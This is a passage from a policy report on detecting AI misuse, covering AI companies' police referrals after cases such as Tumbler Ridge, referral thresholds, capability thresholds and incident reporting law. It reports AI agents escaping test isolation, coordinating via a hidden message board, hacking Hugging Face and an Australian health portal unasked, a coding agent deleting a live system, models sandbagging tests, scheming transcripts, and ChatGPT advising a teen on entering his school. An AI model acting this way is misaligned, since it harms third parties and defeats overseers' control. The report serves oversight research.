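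All of these methods depend on the developer running the model or receiving a record of its use, so they don't work at all for an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Developers have tried to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that other people can restore it with a little further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer. This may make an open model less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't help anyone detect misuse.

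An AI company may discover that a customer is building a harmful system and still be unable to stop it from running. Anthropic found that a customer, probably a consultant in Mali, had used Claude to help write a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and let officials request a dossier on any telephone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the customer, but the finished platform ran on the service's own equipment with locally installed models, so the ban did not affect it.

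Copying models can widen this gap. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. In its experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers had little to do with either subject, and it did not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. If the finding is right, a company that monitors its own service closely could still fail to detect misuse of the same abilities once a competitor has copied them and released the weights.

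Some misuse passes through commercial services, but each company may see only part of it. Anthropic could see only the part of the GTG-1002 campaign that involved Claude, and the dating studio used several companies' models for different jobs. Companies can warn each other about accounts they have already identified, but they could detect a project that looks harmless to each of them only by combining their records.

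Finally, some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their conversations. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't go back through the account's history if a later clue makes it relevant. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. This would require some of its most privacy-conscious customers to give up a protection they have paid for.

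## When an AI company should tell the police

After an AI company bans a dangerous user, that person can still buy a weapon or open another account. The company can also make a referral, which means voluntarily giving the authorities information about the user without a legal demand. The referrals that have become public concern shootings, bomb threats and threats to kill particular people. They show how companies set their thresholds and what happens when they misjudge a case, but they aren't evidence that this kind of monitoring would stop a national catastrophe.

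A reviewer usually has only some text from a stranger and has to guess whether the user is serious, can carry out the threat and will do so soon. Because real attackers are so rare, most alarming conversations probably come from people who will never hurt anyone, but even a small chance of a massacre can justify calling the police. The harm to an innocent person depends largely on how the police respond, which the company doesn't control. A conversation at the front door does far less harm than a search by armed officers.

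### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days. According to Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, employees thought this might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company closed the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

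On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* lists the eight victims. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her account and that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

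After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. Closing the first account had not stopped her from using ChatGPT, and it had made OpenAI's reviewers less likely to notice if her messages became more specific.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary also said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the June account "if it were discovered today". She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago". If the change came before the attack, as this suggests, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. She doesn't mention any such review, which would have taken little work because reviewers had already narrowed the list.

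Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a public letter in April, days before victims' families sued the company in San Francisco on 29 April. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* reported six suits that day, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported seven in April. Teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported 37 other American suits over the shooting.

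The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety reviewers recommended a referral and that its leaders vetoed it to protect the company's reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. Van Rootselaar's messages are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether they described a plan or only violent scenes. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

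British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but officers would have needed grounds to act on violent writing, and their intervention would have had to keep her away from guns for more than seven months.

OpenAI made a similar choice about a teenager in Texas, but the result differed from Tumbler Ridge. Mint reports that he asked ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT played along for hours and advised him where to enter. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since. One good outcome is little evidence that the rule behind the decision was sound, and the conversations, as reported, contained the kind of real-world detail that ought to worry a reviewer most.

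### How many users OpenAI refers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 users a year to the police, and its staff met to discuss about ten difficult cases. Mint reports that investigators wanted to refer far more users, while the legal team argued for more privacy. One case they discussed involved a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. OpenAI had reported the student.

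OpenAI has since announced that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a yearly rate of over 800, more than 25 times the top of the earlier range. The looser criteria probably explain part of the increase, and fear of further lawsuits may explain some of the rest. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it still refers at most a few users per million each year.

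These figures don't show how many of the referred users were dangerous. OpenAI says the referrals are "disrupting violent plots", but Rijo notes that the company gave no number of arrests or charges and no breakdown by country. OpenAI supported the claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a farmer in Brazil.

Brazilian police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on condition that he stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. If so, investigators lacked important evidence, because ChatGPT's replies could help show whether he was pursuing a plan or following a story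 the chatbot had encouraged.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a weapon or a real plan. Anthropic publishes even less about its referrals. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but it excludes cases that Anthropic reports on its own initiative.

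### Threats typed to Claude

At least four cases involving conversations with Claude reached the police between August and December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes the three American cases. In San Antonio, a 22-year-old man allegedly asked Claude on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted local police, who arrested him on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. The article doesn't say how the FBI learned of the conversation.

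On 14 August a San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic told the police four days later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026), an opinionated blog post that draws on a police report obtained by a local newspaper. The company also banned his account. He was not arrested or charged.

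The Florida case began on 26 September, when a woman wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human reviewer judged the threat credible, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Deputies arrested her at home, and she told them she used Claude as a diary. She could face up to 15 years in prison, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The court scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. Press reports from early December mention only the charge.

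Florida's law covers a written threat only if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. A paper diary in a drawer probably wouldn't qualify, but a conversation with Claude might, because Anthropic's staff can read it. If so, the company's monitoring would help turn a private outburst into a crime. A man whom OpenAI had reported for threatening to kill his ex-girlfriend pleaded guilty under the same law in August and received eight years' probation, but a guilty plea doesn't settle whether staff access is enough to meet the law's requirement.

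In the most recent case, on 24 November, a South Korean man angry with Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives as cargo. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. The police searched his home on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI*. They found no explosives, and he said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. Police were still considering whether they could charge him.

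Anthropic was itself the target in the South Korea and San Francisco cases. Any employer would report a threat to bomb its offices, but few employers also hold the accused person's private conversations and choose which ones to show the police. An outside auditor could check whether the company applies a lower threshold for reporting threats against itself.

The referrals were also slow, though the threats might have been urgent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately about the South Korean man, but officers took eight days to reach his door. A real bomber would have had time to act. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should shorten such delays.

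### What the thresholds mean

OpenAI has changed its public wording on when it will tell the police about a user. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, now promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The harm no longer has to be serious or physical, and a "risk" can exist without anyone having made a threat.

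Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share a user's information if it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to keep people or property from being seriously harmed. Its policy on government requests has a stricter exception for emergencies that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Anthropic has not explained which criteria led it to refer the South Korean man.

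"Imminent" limits how far in the future the harm can be, and "credible" requires some reason to think the user is serious and capable. "Good faith" concerns the company's state of mind, so an honest mistake can satisfy it. "Reasonably necessary" adds a check against beliefs that are sincere but unreasonable.

To compare the wordings, suppose that one user spends several evenings writing a story about a school shooting. Another writes in an online diary, late at night, that she is going to shoot her manager, without mentioning a weapon or a day. A third says he has bought a rifle and will take it to his manager's office on Friday. Read literally, the wordings give these results:

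| Wording | Story | Angry diary entry | Rifle and a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: "credible and imminent planning" | No referral | No referral, because she describes no planning | Referral |
| OpenAI, 2026: "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | No referral | Uncertain, because a user need not state a target, means and time | Referral |
| Anthropic's privacy policy: good-faith belief, "reasonably necessary" | No referral | Allowed if the reviewer honestly and reasonably fears that she will act | Allowed |
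| Anthropic's emergency exception: "imminent physical harm or death" | No referral | Uncertain, because nothing shows when she might act | Allowed |

The companies differ most over the diary entry, which is probably also the most common of the three cases. The Florida woman's first message resembled it, but her mention of a new gun made her case more like that of the man with the rifle.

Fiction is harder to judge when it includes real details. A novelist may need to describe a school convincingly, but has little reason to upload a photograph of himself with a gun and a map of the school he attends. Real names, real places and a weapon the user owns are better evidence of a real threat than how violent the writing is.

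If the man with the rifle had chosen a day three months away, his plan would be just as credible but no longer imminent in the ordinary sense. This matters for the gravest threats, because a group growing a pathogen might need months, and a company that waited until the release was imminent would lose most of the time available to stop it. For slow plots that could kill very many people, credibility should therefore count for more than imminence. Without an imminence requirement, companies would flag more innocent people, so the first step should be mild, such as asking a specialist to review the case.

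### The comparison with therapists

People who want AI companies to have a legal duty to warn can cite a well-known American precedent. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim or telling the police.

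The argument for treating AI companies similarly is that they may be the only ones who know of a danger. According to British Columbia's complaint, OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them with the authorities to protect the public. Reporting was optional, so managers could weigh the danger against the company's interests. A legal duty would strengthen the position of employees who want to report a user but meet resistance.

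But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can offer treatment. A company's reviewer reads a stranger's messages, perhaps in translation, after software has searched an enormous number of conversations. A duty covering everything the company "should have known" would be very hard to meet, because after any attack lawyers could find messages that seem like obvious warnings in hindsight. A company that faced lawsuits for missed attackers but not for false alarms would refer almost every user who alarmed its reviewers to the police.

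A narrower duty could apply only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible danger. If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, that duty would have required a referral in June 2025. California later limited its rule for therapists to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and it isn't clear that Van Rootselaar had named any. A duty that depends on human review gives companies a reason to review fewer conversations, so lawmakers would also have to set a minimum standard for review.

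### The harm a referral can do

According to Mint, OpenAI has argued that reporting users too readily could cause unintended harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Tumbler Ridge doesn't refute this argument. Officers who have heard that someone in a mental health crisis owns a gun may arrive ready to shoot, and the person may panic. An internet address can also lead police to someone else who shares the user's connection.

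Automating the decision would add new errors. Freedom Bunker reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during a test in July, and that Anthropic told them about it 81 days later.

Some people may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including some it might have persuaded to get help. Others may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can monitor them. Al-Sibai found that many users were furious about OpenAI's 2025 announcement, but their anger doesn't show how many changed their behaviour.

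Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it would direct suicidal users to crisis lines and not report them to the police, partly to protect their privacy. That is a sensible default, but some people are a danger both to themselves and to others, as Van Rootselaar was.

Companies have milder options than calling the police. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* describes parental controls that notify parents when a linked teenage account breaks ChatGPT's rules on violence. For the Texas teenager, a call to his parents might have been a better first step than silence or a police visit. Telling parents wouldn't be safe in every home, though, since Van Rootselaar's victims included her mother.

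### Lawsuits and legislation by December 2026

Canada's government initially relied on voluntary commitments. After federal ministers met OpenAI in February, the company promised to get better at detecting returning users and to keep working on its referral criteria. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would be accountable for crimes arising from their technology. Such a change could punish a company whose chatbot helped an attacker without requiring any company to report an attacker to the police.

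In the United States, federal law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but doesn't require them to tell the police. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users plan violence, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026). If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win their negligence claims, courts could create a duty to warn before any legislature does, as they did for therapists.

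American companies already have to report child sexual abuse images they find on their services. That duty is easier to apply than a duty to report violent messages would be, because possessing the images is a crime and a reviewer doesn't have to predict what anyone will do. Detection is also improving. The Indian Express reports that in early tests OpenAI's new classifier flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, which roughly doubles its precision. Violent messages have no equivalent test, since the same sentence can be a joke or a threat.

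The European Union has gone furthest towards a general duty to report. Its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely but not imminent. The Act doesn't require companies to search for such information, and lawyers could dispute whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. If it does, an AI company whose reviewers suspected a planned shooting in Europe would have to report it, even if the company's own policy made reporting optional.

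## Early warning from capability tests and incident reports

A company can refer a user to the police only after that user has typed something alarming. Developers can look for risks earlier by testing what a new model can do before release, and by studying incidents in which a model went wrong but did little damage.

### Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

In a dangerous-capability test, a developer's staff give a model tasks such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a virology procedure. They often switch off its safeguards first, since an attacker might bypass them. They then compare the results with thresholds the company wrote down in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these as if-then rules. If a measure of risk reaches one threshold, the safeguards have to reach another, and if they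 can't, the company should pause development or release.

The alarm has to go off before the model is dangerous, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. If scores rise steadily, the highest safe alert threshold is

$$A = D - g\,(t + r) - e$$

Here $D$ is the score at which the model becomes dangerous and $g$ is the number of points it gains each month. The tests are $t$ months apart, stronger safeguards take $r$ months to put in place, and $e$ is the largest amount by which a test could understate the model's ability.

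Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 60 points and gains three points a month. The developer tests it every three months, needs two months to add safeguards, and thinks a test score could be five points too low. The alert threshold should then be 40. A model that scores just under 40 doesn't trigger the alert until the next test, when it scores 49. By the time the safeguards are ready, it scores 55, and its true ability could be 60. If progress doubled to six points a month, the threshold would have to fall to 25.

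Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase in the effective compute used for training, with a sixfold safety buffer.

With a low threshold, more harmless models will set off the alarm and honest users will face unnecessary restrictions. Even with the margin, the threshold may still be too high, since nobody knows exactly how a test score relates to real harm. Abilities can appear suddenly, and the error $e$ may be large. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that researchers have found leading models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

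Published company policies leave much of this unspecified. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. The criteria are demanding, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the proposal they come from. The scores also measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. But a company that had adopted every best practice found among its competitors would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

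### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, Reuters reported. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It then limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

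The High designation therefore served as an early warning, about seven months before Critical. OpenAI also sensibly left a margin for error by tightening its controls when it said it "cannot rule out" the capability, without waiting for proof. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided when its own model had crossed it. By August it also had more direct evidence than a test score, because in July its agents had found unknown flaws and broken into another company's live systems without being told to, which is close to the definition of Critical. The incident involved different models, but several weeks before the designation it had shown what OpenAI's systems could do.

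### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before this, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

Around 26 May, about 46 days before the main attack, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security software raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and blocked the known routes in.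 OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the main attack began four days later.

The people with the best clue apparently lacked the power to act on it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July response. They repaired the server without understanding that agents had been cooperating through it. The 46-day lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm, did not help because the warning never reached them.

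These decisions may look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The response to the May and July signs is harder to excuse, because those signs showed that isolation had already failed. The account of these early signs comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

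### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort through security records, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the attackers' first recovered actions to 9 July.

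OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on their own network, which they didn't yet connect with the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies compared their findings and established the link within a day.

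The second incident took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government's systems did not detect it. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing past activity for misbehaviour by its models.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Main intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
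| Victim noticed | In the week of 13 July | Did not notice |
| Developer understood its own role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July | 23 September |
| Delay from intrusion to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

OpenAI was unaware of the access for about 55 of those 84 days, then knew about it for another 29 without telling Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the victim's time. But a short, provisional warning would have let Australian investigators check the portal's records while they were fresher.

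Officials were then slow to pass the warning on. OpenAI had sent it to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The department took five days to pass it to the national cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A developer that found evidence of a coming catastrophe would need a named official it could telephone at any hour.

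The harm in this case seems to have been small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding "no evidence of patient records being accessed". The incident was still a valuable warning because it showed that agents could cross a government's barriers during an ordinary research task, without being told to hack. If Australia had known in June, other governments could have checked their own portals three months earlier.

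Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attacker's. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards against misuse can therefore delay the people responding to an attack, unless AI companies approve trusted responders in advance.

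### Reporting duties and deadlines

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires only that they report without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
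|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |

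In the EU, a developer's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but a report filed quickly will often contain little more than the fact that something happened.

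How each law defines an incident matters more than its deadline. California's definition covers catastrophes, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report it in California would have depended on the deception clause, which lawyers could dispute. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and Mehta notes that the EU's rules largely exclude internal tools that a company never intends to sell. The Medicare access would probably not have met any of these definitions. The laws could therefore exclude the minor incidents that give the most warning.

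Reporting deadlines run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so even if the Medicare access had been reportable, a deadline could have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI found out. A developer that searches its records less carefully would find fewer incidents to report. The reports go to regulators in California, New York or Brussels, and these particular laws don't require the developer to tell the victim.

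There are few official statistics so far. California's emergency office must publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six reports. The reports did not include the Medicare case, although the company had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying publication can be right for the public, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the victim needs to know sooner.

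California's law also requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could encourage companies to write vaguer promises, which would make the policies less useful for early warning.

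### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee may know about a danger that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

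The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who came across the evidence might have to rely on general employment law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An employee who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 could hardly have been sure that it met that definition. EU whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect a wider group, including contractors and job applicants.

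Legal protection helps someone whose warning a manager has rejected, but it does less when a warning gets lost between teams, as the May observations apparently did. To prevent that, a company needs someone whose job is to collect such reports and challenge the people running the tests. Stelling and colleagues found little sign of such a role in the published policies. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

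### Looking for incidents from outside

Researchers outside the companies can look for incidents using open-source intelligence, the analysis of information anyone can lawfully see. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues propose using it to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons monitoring and human rights investigation, and listed 12 kinds of evidence.

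Three methods would take priority. Analysts would collect conversations with AI systems that users post online and check them for deceptive or disobedient behaviour by the systems. They would search public internet records for signs that an AI system was making unexpected connections or copying itself to other machines. They would also compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions.

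So far only the first of these methods has a substantial record. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system appeared to pursue hidden or unauthorised aims. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Outsiders can therefore find such behaviour without a company's permission, but the count doesn't measure how common it is, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones. The rise could also partly reflect wider use of agents. One of the think tank's researchers, Tommy Shaffer Shane, also advised Bollinger and colleagues, so their praise for the method isn't independent.

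The rest of the proposal is still only a design, and Bollinger and colleagues say that they have not validated their frameworks against real incidents. They also say that no one can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run leading models for others. But cloud providers see most of that traffic, and they would learn a good deal about ordinary customers by monitoring it. This monitoring would also probably have missed the July agents, whose models ran on OpenAI's own systems.

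The specialists doubted that inhuman speed is a sign of an autonomous agent, because ordinary automated software is also that fast. Speed did help Anthropic recognise the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but Anthropic could also see what the accounts were asking for. For outside observers, who can't see those requests, Bollinger and colleagues consider it more telling when a system does far more than its task requires. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

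### A warning system modelled on bank supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that checking banks one at a time was not enough, because many banks held similar assets and could fail together. An international agreement called Basel III made banks keep larger financial cushions against risky assets and let supervisors raise the requirements when lending grew quickly. In July 2026 Mehta proposed a similar system for the AI models that companies use internally.

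Its first layer would send warnings to people who can act on them. Company staff, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. Officials there would rank the reports and send them to standing groups responsible for responding to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft of models. Each group would have agreed on its emergency steps in advance.

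A clearinghouse could notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two companies' safeguards in one month. It might also have connected the July attack with OpenAI sooner, if OpenAI had reported the compromise of its server on 5 July and Hugging Face had sent in its evidence on 16 July.

The second layer would turn measurements into safety requirements. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

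$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

$C$ is the effective compute used to train the model. $A$ measures how independently it can act and $R$ how many other systems and users it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme model in the industry. Suppose $C$ is $10^{26}$ FLOP, $A$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.01 because the model is confined to a test environment, which gives an ECAR of $9 \times 10^{23}$. If the model gains enough access to raise $R$ to 0.5, its ECAR rises 50-fold, and the company would have to add controls such as stricter isolation or an outside audit.

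The other two measurements would adjust those requirements. One is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the other is the number of hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to its internals count as 300.

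Just before the July attack, the agents would have had a low ECAR because their supposed isolation would have made $R$ very low. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum $R$ for highly capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. But OpenAI didn't know how far its agents could reach until after they had used that access. The scales are also relative, so a model's score could fall because a competitor released a more independent one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

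Companies could also choose flattering values for $A$ and $R$, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. The Basel rules limit this by setting a floor on a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta likewise proposes that officials publish standard scoring tables and let auditors check how companies apply them.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but there is no comparable way to measure an AI model's capability. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, whereas nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned system that is already spreading. Precise-looking ratios could therefore give officials false confidence.

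A government could also use the clearinghouse to watch companies' progress, or to punish companies that are out of favour. Mehta proposes keeping users' data and model weights out of the reports, limiting by law how officials may use the reports, and making the system expire unless legislators renew it. These safeguards would be needed from the start, because a less trustworthy government could later inherit a voluntary scheme and all its data.

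Mehta proposes a design for this system but reports no experiments. It would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies suggested for the job can require reports. Staff would then rehearse cases such as an insider stealing a model, and measure how long a warning took to reach someone who could act on it.

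## Screening DNA orders and watching for new pathogens

A group planning a biological attack with an open-weight model can avoid the AI companies' monitoring, but it still needs genetic material, equipment and people who can do the laboratory work. If it releases a pathogen, traces will appear in patients and in sewage. DNA suppliers and public health laboratories may therefore notice an attack even if nobody detected the computing used to plan it.

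### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

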